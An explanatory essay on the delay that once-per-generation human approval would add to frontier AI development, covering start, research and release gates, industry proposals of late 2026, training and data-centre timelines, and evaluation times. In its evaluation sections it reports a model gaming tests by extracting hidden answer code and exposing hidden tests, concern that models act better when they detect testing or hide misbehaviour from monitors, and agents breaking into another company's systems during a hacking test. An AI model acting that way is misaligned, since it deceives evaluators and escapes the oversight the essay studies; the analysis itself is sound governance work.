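# The delay cost of human approval once per frontier model generation

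## What would it mean for people to approve each model generation once?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what any current system can do. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each generation is built on a large new training run, and between generations the company improves its existing model and sells the result as an update. Several researchers and company heads have proposed that developers should need human approval before taking a particular step with each new generation, such as training the model or using it to develop the next one. The developer would need this approval once per generation and could run experiments in between without it.

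The argument that such a rule would cause little delay is that a generation takes many months to build, a review takes weeks, and the developer needs only one review per generation. The lag would therefore be small and the same each time. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, came close to this view when he noted that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and those only once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. His claim is about burden in general and does not establish how many days the next run would wait.

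Four quantities help to pin the question down. The review time, r, is the number of days from a complete submission to a decision. The slack, s, counts the days of the review that would have gone by anyway, because some other unfinished piece of work was holding back the run. The added delay, d, is what remains:

d = max(0, r − s)

The generation interval, T, is the number of days from one generation to the next without any review. The delay, d, is the number of days that review adds. Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers need 40 days while electricians need another 25 days to finish the data centre. The review then delays the run by 15 days, or 5% of a 300-day generation interval. If the electricians need 60 days, the review adds no delay. Someone who says approval adds a small, fixed lag is claiming that d is small relative to T and stays the same from one generation to the next.

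### From data centre to release

The first step is building the cluster. The developer, or a cloud company it rents from, raises the money, secures the electricity, builds a data centre and fills it with chips. Belfield extrapolated from the trend as of 2024 and estimated that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, roughly the demand of a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. One cluster can serve more than one model generation.

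Meanwhile, researchers run small experiments to find out which changes to the model's design, data or training procedure are worth including in the big run. These experiments continue through every later stage, on whatever chips the big run leaves free, so work on one generation usually starts while the previous one is still in training.

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest single computation. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, across a very large body of text and code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor, since predicting data well and compressing it well are mathematically the same task. He holds that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. The most capable systems take months to train, according to Belfield, and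 tie up a large part of a company's computing power. A mistake in a run of that size is very expensive, so developers plan and check a great deal before starting.

Post-training then turns the raw predictor into a usable system. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores.

Post-training also makes it hard to say where one generation ends and the next begins. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi uses OpenAI's published figures to compare GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He finds little difference in pretraining and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. He allows that the figures may be off, partly because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. But the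 timing fits Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which dates a sharp acceleration in the best models' scores to April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned more heavily to reinforcement learning. A regulator would have found several generations to approve in those years by counting jumps in ability but few by counting new pretraining runs, so how often a developer has to stop depends on the wording of the approval trigger.

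Testing overlaps with post-training. Company staff and outside evaluators measure what the model can do, especially whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and check whether it behaves as its makers intend. Depending on the results, the company may do more post-training.

Next, often before the tests are over, employees start to use the model to write code, run experiments and analyse results. At this point the new model begins to help build its successor. This loop, in which AI models help to build better AI models that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

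Some outside evidence supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic with extensive access and found that by October 2026 the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing for himself, reports this finding and two doubts about it. Anthropic blacked out much of the data in the public version, and its spending on computing grew even faster than its models' abilities, which might explain the gain without any help from AI.

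Release comes last, to everyone at once or to a few chosen customers first.

### Three places for a gate

Approval could come before the successor training run starts, at a start gate. Belfield describes how this gate might develop from milder rules. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later, the regulator would require a risk assessment before the run, for which the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. The safety case would probably include evidence of the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of information security, and a testing plan. Outside assessors would comment on it. Eventually, regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A run would not go ahead unless they were satisfied that the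 risk was low enough.

A start gate holds up pretraining and everything that follows from it. Data centre construction, small experiments, safety research, and sales and updates of the current model can continue. For example, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, its small-scale research and development continued, according to Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet.

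Belfield thinks the start gate would be a small burden on developers, because frontier runs are long and expensive and developers already assess risk when planning them. That seems right for the paperwork, since a developer would have written the assessment anyway, but it is less clearly right for the wait. If the regulator takes two months to reply, the developer loses whatever part of that time it can't fill with other necessary work.

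Reviewers at the start gate also have little to look at, because the model does not exist yet. Belfield himself points out that people often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after release. Reviewers would have to judge from the developer's forecast, its security arrangements and the behaviour of the previous model.

A second possible time for approval is after training, before the developer uses the new model for capability research, meaning research that aims to make future models more capable. At this research gate, reviewers have a finished model to examine. The drawback is that a dangerous model would already exist, and a thief could steal it or it could misbehave during testing.

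The research gate directly holds up very little, because engineers keep building the data centre, researchers keep running their experiments, and the previous model keeps helping them. The developer loses the difference between the new model's help and the old one's. If that difference is slight, a 60-day review might delay the successor by far fewer than 60 days. If the new model would have doubled the pace of research, the same review causes a much longer delay. The delay from a start gate depends on how much work is in progress, but the delay from a research gate also depends on how good the new model is at AI research, which nobody knows until they have tried it.

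The approval could also come just before public release. Belfield describes a release gate at which regulators authorise the deployment of potentially high-risk models based on independent tests. If the tests do not show that the model and its safeguards are acceptably safe, the regulators can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further post-training. This delays customers' access and the developer's revenue, but it need not delay the successor model, because the developer can keep using the unreleased model internally while the regulators deliberate. Of the three options, the release gate therefore delays research the least, but it also does the least to address recursive self-improvement.

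A company can hold itself back at more than one of these gates. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. He still regards a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he wants the industry to slow down enough to steer. The law would apply to frontier companies and leave smaller ones alone. As Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology outlet, and Mynavi News report them, the principles are these:

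1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The authorities can block the release, the training or the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
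3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access close to that of an employee, on the model of banking supervision.
4. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, the developer observes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency may lengthen, before it uses that model to advance the next ones. Safety work is exempt.
5. The authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, CAISSI, the US government's AI testing body, being the example. Amodei names no values. He prefers this to a cap on computing power.

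The second and fifth principles cover all three gates, since a regulator could stop a training run, an internal use or a release. A developer that needs approval has to wait for the regulator to act, so a slow or understaffed regulator can delay it without finding anything wrong, whereas under a power to block it can go ahead unless the regulator objects. As reported, Amodei's scheme looks more like a power to block, although a statute could go either way. The September essay's formula, that companies take adequate time to make models safe and outside evaluators confirm it, leans towards required approval.

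It is unclear whether the power to block a model would have much effect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that the big companies already test their models before release, and he finds nothing in the plan about who decides that a result is bad enough or what happens when it is.

The fourth principle, which Häggström (2026) quotes at length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, deals with the loop between generations. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end is what he calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. He says AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future.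 He uses the waiting period to draw a line somewhere between the two ends. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* likens its purpose to that of a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

Some people who worry about full RSI are also wary of this kind of rule. Hyperdimensional supports laws that keep humans in practical control of AI development, but warns that alarm over RSI could lead governments to treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect, though the field has long worked that way. One approval per generation might fit that position better than a 60-to-90-day ban on one use of a model, since it would put a person in charge without forbidding the use, but Hyperdimensional does not discuss that choice.

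Anthropic has begun a trial of its own. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities. Staff may use the model for safety and security research during those days once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally, Mynavi News reports, and the wait gives human researchers time to study it. Amodei presents the trial as an experiment and admits that 14 days is far shorter than the period he wants the law to require, according to Diario TI. The company may lengthen the wait later.

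Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, finds the offer almost worthless and estimates that it would gain less than three months over six generations. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes the offer's enforcement, because Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work and which as capability work, and so sets the limits of its own exemption. The boundary between the two is blurred. Part of Anthropic's current alignment work, which aims to make models behave as intended, consists of revising its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data, and better environments or cleaner data may well make the next model more capable too. Under a legal waiting period, somebody outside the company would have to rule on such cases, and each ruling would itself be a small review.

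Pachocki published a different type of proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on limits on model development and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The main measure for the limits would be perplexity.

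Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For each token in a test text, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as somebody choosing between two equally likely options. On test data from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, those are perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Although the differences are small, OpenAI began to get solutions to open mathematical problems it had been posing to its models after it moved to the 0.76 model. The company expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where perplexity is almost exactly 2, but does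 not know what they will be.

Because perplexity tracks pretraining, a perplexity limit would act mostly as a start gate. A developer that expected its planned run to end below the agreed value would have to wait or stop the run short. Post-training could continue, and because it makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity, developers could still make a good deal of progress without crossing the limit. Pachocki lists this weakness, and also notes that companies test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. At the research gate, he calls for shared norms on attacking a model's safety case to find its flaws before anybody first uses the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

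Reuters found that the plan does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Earlier in the autumn, Pachocki had said that voluntary company frameworks might have to become mandatory standards involving auditors, governments or international bodies (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). But the wider plan that OpenAI's leaders published on the day of Amodei's second essay relies on standards agreed among companies and gives government no specific role, according to Diario TI. If the companies themselves judge whether they have met the milestone, a limit is closer to a mutual promise than to an approval.

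### Why a waiting period is not an approval

Under a waiting period, the developer may use the model after a fixed time, such as 60 or 90 days, even if nobody has examined it and whatever any examination found, unless an authority uses a separate power to stop it. Under an approval requirement, the developer must wait until reviewers are satisfied, which could take a week or a year, or never happen. A developer can therefore build a waiting period into its schedule years ahead, but can only estimate the length of a review.

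A waiting period and an approval rule also give developers different incentives. Better evidence doesn't shorten a waiting period, so a developer gains nothing by submitting it. Under an approval rule, good evidence may shorten the wait, and a refusal can make the developer fix the model. But the developer also has to wait while the reviewers are busy with something else.

A law could require both a waiting period and a review without adding the two delays together. If a waiting period of W days and a review of r days start together, the model stays out of capability research for whichever is longer, max(W, r). With a waiting period of 60 days, a review that takes 45 adds nothing, and a review that takes 100 adds 40. Amodei's principles allow for something like this, because the 60 to 90 days would guarantee embedded evaluators and licensed auditors some time to work, and the authorities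 could block internal use if the findings were bad.

Amodei would let the agency lengthen the period "substantially", which blurs the distinction between a waiting period and an approval. If the agency did so rarely, and on published grounds, developers could still plan on a delay of 90 days per generation. If it lengthened the period each time until its staff were satisfied, it would in effect be running an approval, and developers could no longer predict how long they would wait.

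## How long does it take to build a frontier model?

Developers rarely publish their schedules. Outsiders can estimate pretraining time fairly well from some companies' disclosures, and data centre construction time from satellite images, but they know much less about how long post-training and testing take. Most of the usable figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres.

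### Pretraining

OpenAI's GPT-4 took 95 days to train, Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 89, according to Epoch AI. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer figures are scarce. The latest frontier model on Epoch's list is xAI's Grok 3, published in February 2025 after 90 days of training. The most recent model of any size is LG's EXAONE 4.0, published in July 2025 after 133 days. The list has no runs from 2026.

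Some long training runs use relatively little computation. LG's 133-day run used less than a hundredth of the computation behind Grok 3. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi spent 180 days training Falcon-180B, using about a ninetieth of Grok 3's computation. Both probably had far fewer chips than xAI, so their run lengths are a poor guide to how long a frontier company would need.

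The computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips times the useful speed of each chip times how long they run. Computation grew about 17-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 3, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, while the length of the run hardly changed. xAI got the extra computation from more and faster chips.

Over the long term, training runs have lengthened. Epoch AI finds that training times for notable models have grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, and those for the largest language models have grown faster. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time for 38 models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it came out, and found growth by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. On that trend, frontier runs would reach nine months, about the longest that Epoch thinks makes economic sense,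 around 2027.

That line is a poor guide to current run lengths because much of the growth came early. GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020, Google's PaLM took 64 in 2022 and GPT-4 took 95 in 2023. If run length had kept growing by 1.4 times a year after GPT-4, a model published at the same time as Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days, twice as long as xAI needed.

That leaves two reasonable guesses for the length of a frontier run in late 2026. If run lengths have stayed flat, it is about three months. If they began to grow again after Grok 3, at 1.4 times a year, it is about five and a half months. The lower end of Amodei's proposed waiting period, 60 days, would be two-thirds of the shorter run and a little over a third of the longer one.

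### Post-training and testing

Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later.

GPT-5.5 may have taken little more than a month to go from the end of pretraining to release. In late March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, which relied on a report in The Information. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Pretraining may have ended before the memo, so a month is a minimum.

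*OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (Axios, 2026) reports that some Nvidia employees tried the model for several weeks before its release, so outside testing probably overlapped with the last of the post-training. OpenAI was also shutting down its video app, Sora, that month, partly to free computing power for Spud. On release day, software developers still had to wait for access while OpenAI added more protections against hacking.

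OpenAI has published a good deal about its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but little about its schedule. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's tests and safeguards. Its section on data and training describes Astra's reinforcement learning only in general terms and gives no dates or lengths for it. OpenAI writes that Astra had to pass alignment tests and then go through "an initial period of restricted deployment" before most staff could use it as a coding agent, but does not give the length of that period.

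A few dates are available because OpenAI had security problems in the summer of 2026. In July, some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August it determined that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability that requires stronger safeguards under its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously slowed one of its own models for that reason.

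OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after that determination. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published two days before the release, states that the two-week stop had covered some of Astra's own training, so Astra was still in training less than two months before customers got it. The 27 days cover the final round of safeguards and tests, but some testing came earlier, and OpenAI has not published a total.

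Another reason post-training is hard to time is that its length is partly a commercial decision. A pretraining run has a planned size and therefore a planned end, but a developer can stop reinforcement learning whenever the model is good enough to sell, then continue training and release the result as an update. Companies also consider what their competitors are doing when they decide how long to train. GPT-5.5, for instance, came out one week after Anthropic's latest model.

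### The data centre

Time to build a cluster depends mostly on its size. Epoch AI uses "lead time" for the period from planning a new model to deploying it, and estimates how it grows with a company's investment in computing:

- Below about $30 million the company can rent chips almost at once.
- Between $30 million and $1 billion it buys chips, which takes about half a year.
- At around $3 billion it usually needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years.
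- At $10 billion to $30 billion it needs a very large data centre and perhaps a power plant, which take two to three years.
- At around $300 billion there are not enough chip factories, and a new one takes four to five years.

Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly a year to lead times. Later in the same article, it says lead times might grow by four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", which doesn't match its earlier figure of a year. A range of four months to a year is fairer.

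Even so, longer lead times could slow growth a lot. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times Epoch expects this around 2035. The estimate covers all of a company's computing, so a single training run can keep growing at the old pace for another year or two if the company gives it a larger share of the chips.

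Data center build times vary widely. xAI built Colossus, in Memphis, in 122 days and filled it with over 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Projects of that sort typically took one to two years. The largest sites now have ten times as much computing power and are usually measured against one gigawatt of electricity, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives times from the start of construction to one gigawatt that range from 1 to 3.6 years, some of them forecasts. The shortest was xAI's own projection of 12 months for Colossus 2. At Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses, the builder aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after starting work. Meta expects to finish its Hyperion cluster in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years.

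These dates are approximate. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images of cleared land or from local permits. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, because workers still have to install racks and connect the network. It estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, and the estimates it could check against another reference point were within a factor of 1.5.

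Sites also miss their forecast dates. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt of total power by July 2026. A year later it put their IT power, which counts the computers but not their cooling, at 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2, 1,037 for the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic, 824 for Abilene, 676 for Meta's Prometheus and 636 for Microsoft's site near Atlanta. Total power is usually about 1.3 times IT power. By that ratio the first three had passed a gigawatt, but Prometheus was at about 880 megawatts and the Microsoft site at about 830, six and eight months after their forecast dates. Epoch had called the Microsoft site borderline from the start. Epoch also points out that plans can change after construction begins. For example, OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has another site, has banned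 future data centres.

AI data center campuses open building by building, so a developer can start using a site long before it is complete. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New Carlisle already runs at over a gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* (2026) projects that its capacity will nearly double by 2028. Hyperion's first phase should open in January 2028, well before the whole site is ready.

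Developers also do not need a new cluster for each generation. Epoch's study of chip lifespans found that major Nvidia and Google designs since 2017 had trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, and the median time from a chip's release to its last frontier run was 3.9 years. Data centres last longer than chips. A company may spend two years building one and then train several models in it, so only the first model has to wait the full two years.

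The main durations are below. The year is when the model came out, or when the site reached or should reach the stated size.

| Stage | Duration | Model or site | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 95 days | GPT-4 (history) | 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Pretraining | 100 days | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (history) | 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Pretraining | 89 days | Llama 3.1-405B (history) | 2024 | Epoch AI |
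| Pretraining | 90 days | Grok 3 | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Pretraining | 133 days | EXAONE 4.0 (much smaller) | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| End of pretraining to release | About a month or more | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | The Decoder; Axios |
| Reinforcement learning | Not disclosed | GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | OpenAI |
| Restricted use by staff | Not disclosed | GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | OpenAI |
| Possible "Critical" finding to release | 27 days | GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | OpenAI; OpenAI |
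| Construction, about 100,000 chips | 122 days | Colossus | 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Construction to 1 GW | 12 months (projected) | Colossus 2 | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Construction to 1.2 GW | About 2 years (planned) | Stargate Abilene | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Construction to 1 GW | 1 to 3.6 years | Range across tracked sites | As of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Lead time for over 1.5 GW | 4 to 5 years (planned) | Hyperion | 2029–30 | Epoch AI |

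### Why the stages don't add up to the interval

Outsiders can date most of the stages of Grok 3's development. According to Epoch AI's table of record-setting sites, Colossus took 122 days to build and had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips on 2 September 2024. xAI released Grok 3 168 days later, on 17 February 2025. The training run took 90 of those days, which leaves 78 for starting up, post-training, testing and anything else. If construction ended around 2 September, the whole sequence took about 290 days. The stages still overlapped, because Colossus had doubled in size by the release, so xAI was installing more chips while the model was in training.

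A second model on the same cluster would not require the 122 days. Its training run could start before the first model's release, because the chips are free once the first run ends. In an invented example, every model takes 300 days from first experiments to release, and the developer starts a new one every 100 days. Customers then get a new model every 100 days, and three are in progress at any moment. The 300 days are the duration of the work on one model, and the 100 days are the generation interval, T.

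OpenAI works with this kind of overlap. After the Hugging Face break-in, it also held back some large reinforcement-learning runs for what it calls future versions of Astra. It restarted the largest of these runs on 28 August, six days before it released the first Astra to anyone.

Training took up half of the interval between Meta's first two generations of Llama models and about a quarter of the next, counting only the largest model in each release. Epoch's list has LLaMA-65B in February 2023, Llama 2-70B 144 days later and Llama 3.1-405B another 371 days after that. Their training runs took 21, 72 and 89 days. Llama 2 used only about 1.5 times as much computation as LLaMA, while Llama 3.1 used about 47 times as much as Llama 2. Pretraining took only 17 days longer for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 2, so most of the additional time between releases went into other work or waiting for chips.

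### Two intervals for OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 392 days after it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Earlier gaps were much longer. By Epoch's publication dates, GPT-4 came 1,021 days after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 876 days after GPT-4. Segreto's blog post *The Release Clock*, which measures the days between each major company's flagship releases, puts the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at 29 months, but it is nearly 34 by Epoch's dates. The correction strengthens his finding that individual companies have sped up.

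OpenAI released several other models in the 392 days between GPT-5 and Astra. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.2 to 11 December 2025, 126 days after GPT-5. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, followed 56 days later, on 5 February 2026. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, puts GPT-5.4 about six weeks before GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April. GPT-5.6 Sol came next, and then Astra, 133 days after GPT-5.5.

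That makes six steps from GPT-5 to Astra, an average of about 65 days each (392 ÷ 6). The average depends only on the two end dates and the number of steps, so it is affected by which models are counted but not by errors in the dates of the models in between. Adding GPT-5.1, which the count leaves out, lowers the average to 56 days. Also extending the series to 22 September 2026, when OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card, lowers it to 51. If GPT-5.1 is left out and GPT-5.3-Codex is also excluded because it was a specialised model, the average is 78 days.

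Sixty-five days is shorter than any recent frontier pretraining run with a known length. Either OpenAI had several large runs going at once, or it made some of these models by further post-training an earlier one. The second explanation fits at least part of the series, since thezvi found that pretraining barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But a small change in version number does not always mean a small change in capability. Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, called GPT-5.5 "a new class of intelligence".

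GPT-5.5 also came from a new pretraining run, if Altman's memo was accurate. Astra may well have too, since OpenAI credits part of Astra's better alignment to changes in the pretraining data. Counting those two runs as generations gives intervals of 259 and 133 days, which fall between the other two figures.

The 392 days also include some delay that T should exclude. OpenAI had already stopped part of Astra's training for two weeks and held back parts of its release. If the stop delayed the release by the full two weeks, the interval without it would have been 378 days, and the other hold-ups may have added more delay. This correction is small compared with the difference between the two ways of counting. For OpenAI, T is about 390 days if a generation means a new whole-number version, and about 65 days if every release in the series counts.

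## How long would a review take?

No board has published a record of approving successor runs, so any estimate of the review time, r, has to come from similar work. The closest match is the testing that outside evaluators do on finished models before release. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that a model is safe, and recorded the dates. Regulators of drugs and rockets are a more distant comparison, but they work to deadlines and can refuse an application.

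### Testing a finished model

Outside evaluators have often had only one or two weeks with a new frontier model before its release. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected these periods from the reports of developers and evaluators:

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
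| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's AI testing body, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological threats.

The useful time was sometimes even shorter. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and researchers cited by miclchen say that AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with the model. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and had preliminary findings ten days later. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and finished two weeks before OpenAI released the model, which gave OpenAI some time to act on the results but also time to change the model after the tests.

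Some evaluators have had longer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before deployment. One chose "more than three weeks" and another "more than two weeks"; the longest option was more than five weeks. Both answers are self-reported and describe each company's most generous case.

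These figures measure how much time the evaluators were given, which may be less than they needed. With more time, an evaluator can write tests suited to the model and rerun the ones that break, but the developer has to assign staff to help and may have to postpone its launch. None of these evaluators was deciding whether the launch could go ahead. A board with that power would probably want longer, so one to two weeks is closer to a minimum than to an average.

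An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets companies voluntarily give the US government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days of testing before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners" and apply only to models that agencies designate on the basis of classified hacking tests, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the scheme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing centre, has only a consulting role.

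An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Mondaq describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation, so neither number is evidence of how long the testing takes. It is also unclear how many of the 30 days the agencies use. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the framework it finalised in August.

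At the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners when it introduced the model on 26 June, and planned general release "in the coming weeks", according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Other customers had to wait, but the delay was not a fixed-length test.

Companies disclose even less about the reviews they do before their staff start using a model. OpenAI has not published how long its review of Astra took, and Anthropic's 14 days are a waiting period, not a review.

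### What the evaluators could not settle

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, mainly to measure its time horizon, but did not get a usable result. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

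The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. If each cheating attempt counted as a failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. If those attempts counted as successes, it was over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, mainly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in what models can do.

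More days would have helped with part of this. METR thinks the wording of its instructions affects how often a model cheats, so it could have changed the wording and rerun the tests. But a model that is too capable for the existing tasks requires new, harder ones, and writing those takes much longer than running them. A board could shorten its reviews a good deal by preparing harder tests before the model arrives.

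METR's other difficulty was access. Sol misbehaved openly, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI caught and reported the behaviour. If a later model appears to misbehave less, evaluators will need to know whether it has improved or has learned to hide its misbehaviour from the monitors. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't establish this, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give embedded evaluators nearly the same access as employees, but thezvi reports that the companies have not given all of it, partly to protect their intellectual property. Without that access, even a long review could leave the question open.

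### Reviewing the developer's argument

Approval would involve reading the developer's safety case as well as testing the model. METR has twice reviewed written arguments of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

The first document was Anthropic's assessment of the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed the version dated 11 February and published its findings on 12 March, 29 days later. By then Anthropic had revised the document. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak, and suspected that the model might behave better when it recognises a test. METR was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A board deciding before the model's first use would not have had that evidence.

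The second review took 52 days. It covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether the model could automate research and development. The timeline in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) starts on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic shared unpublished supporting material. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April, and the final versions on 27 April.

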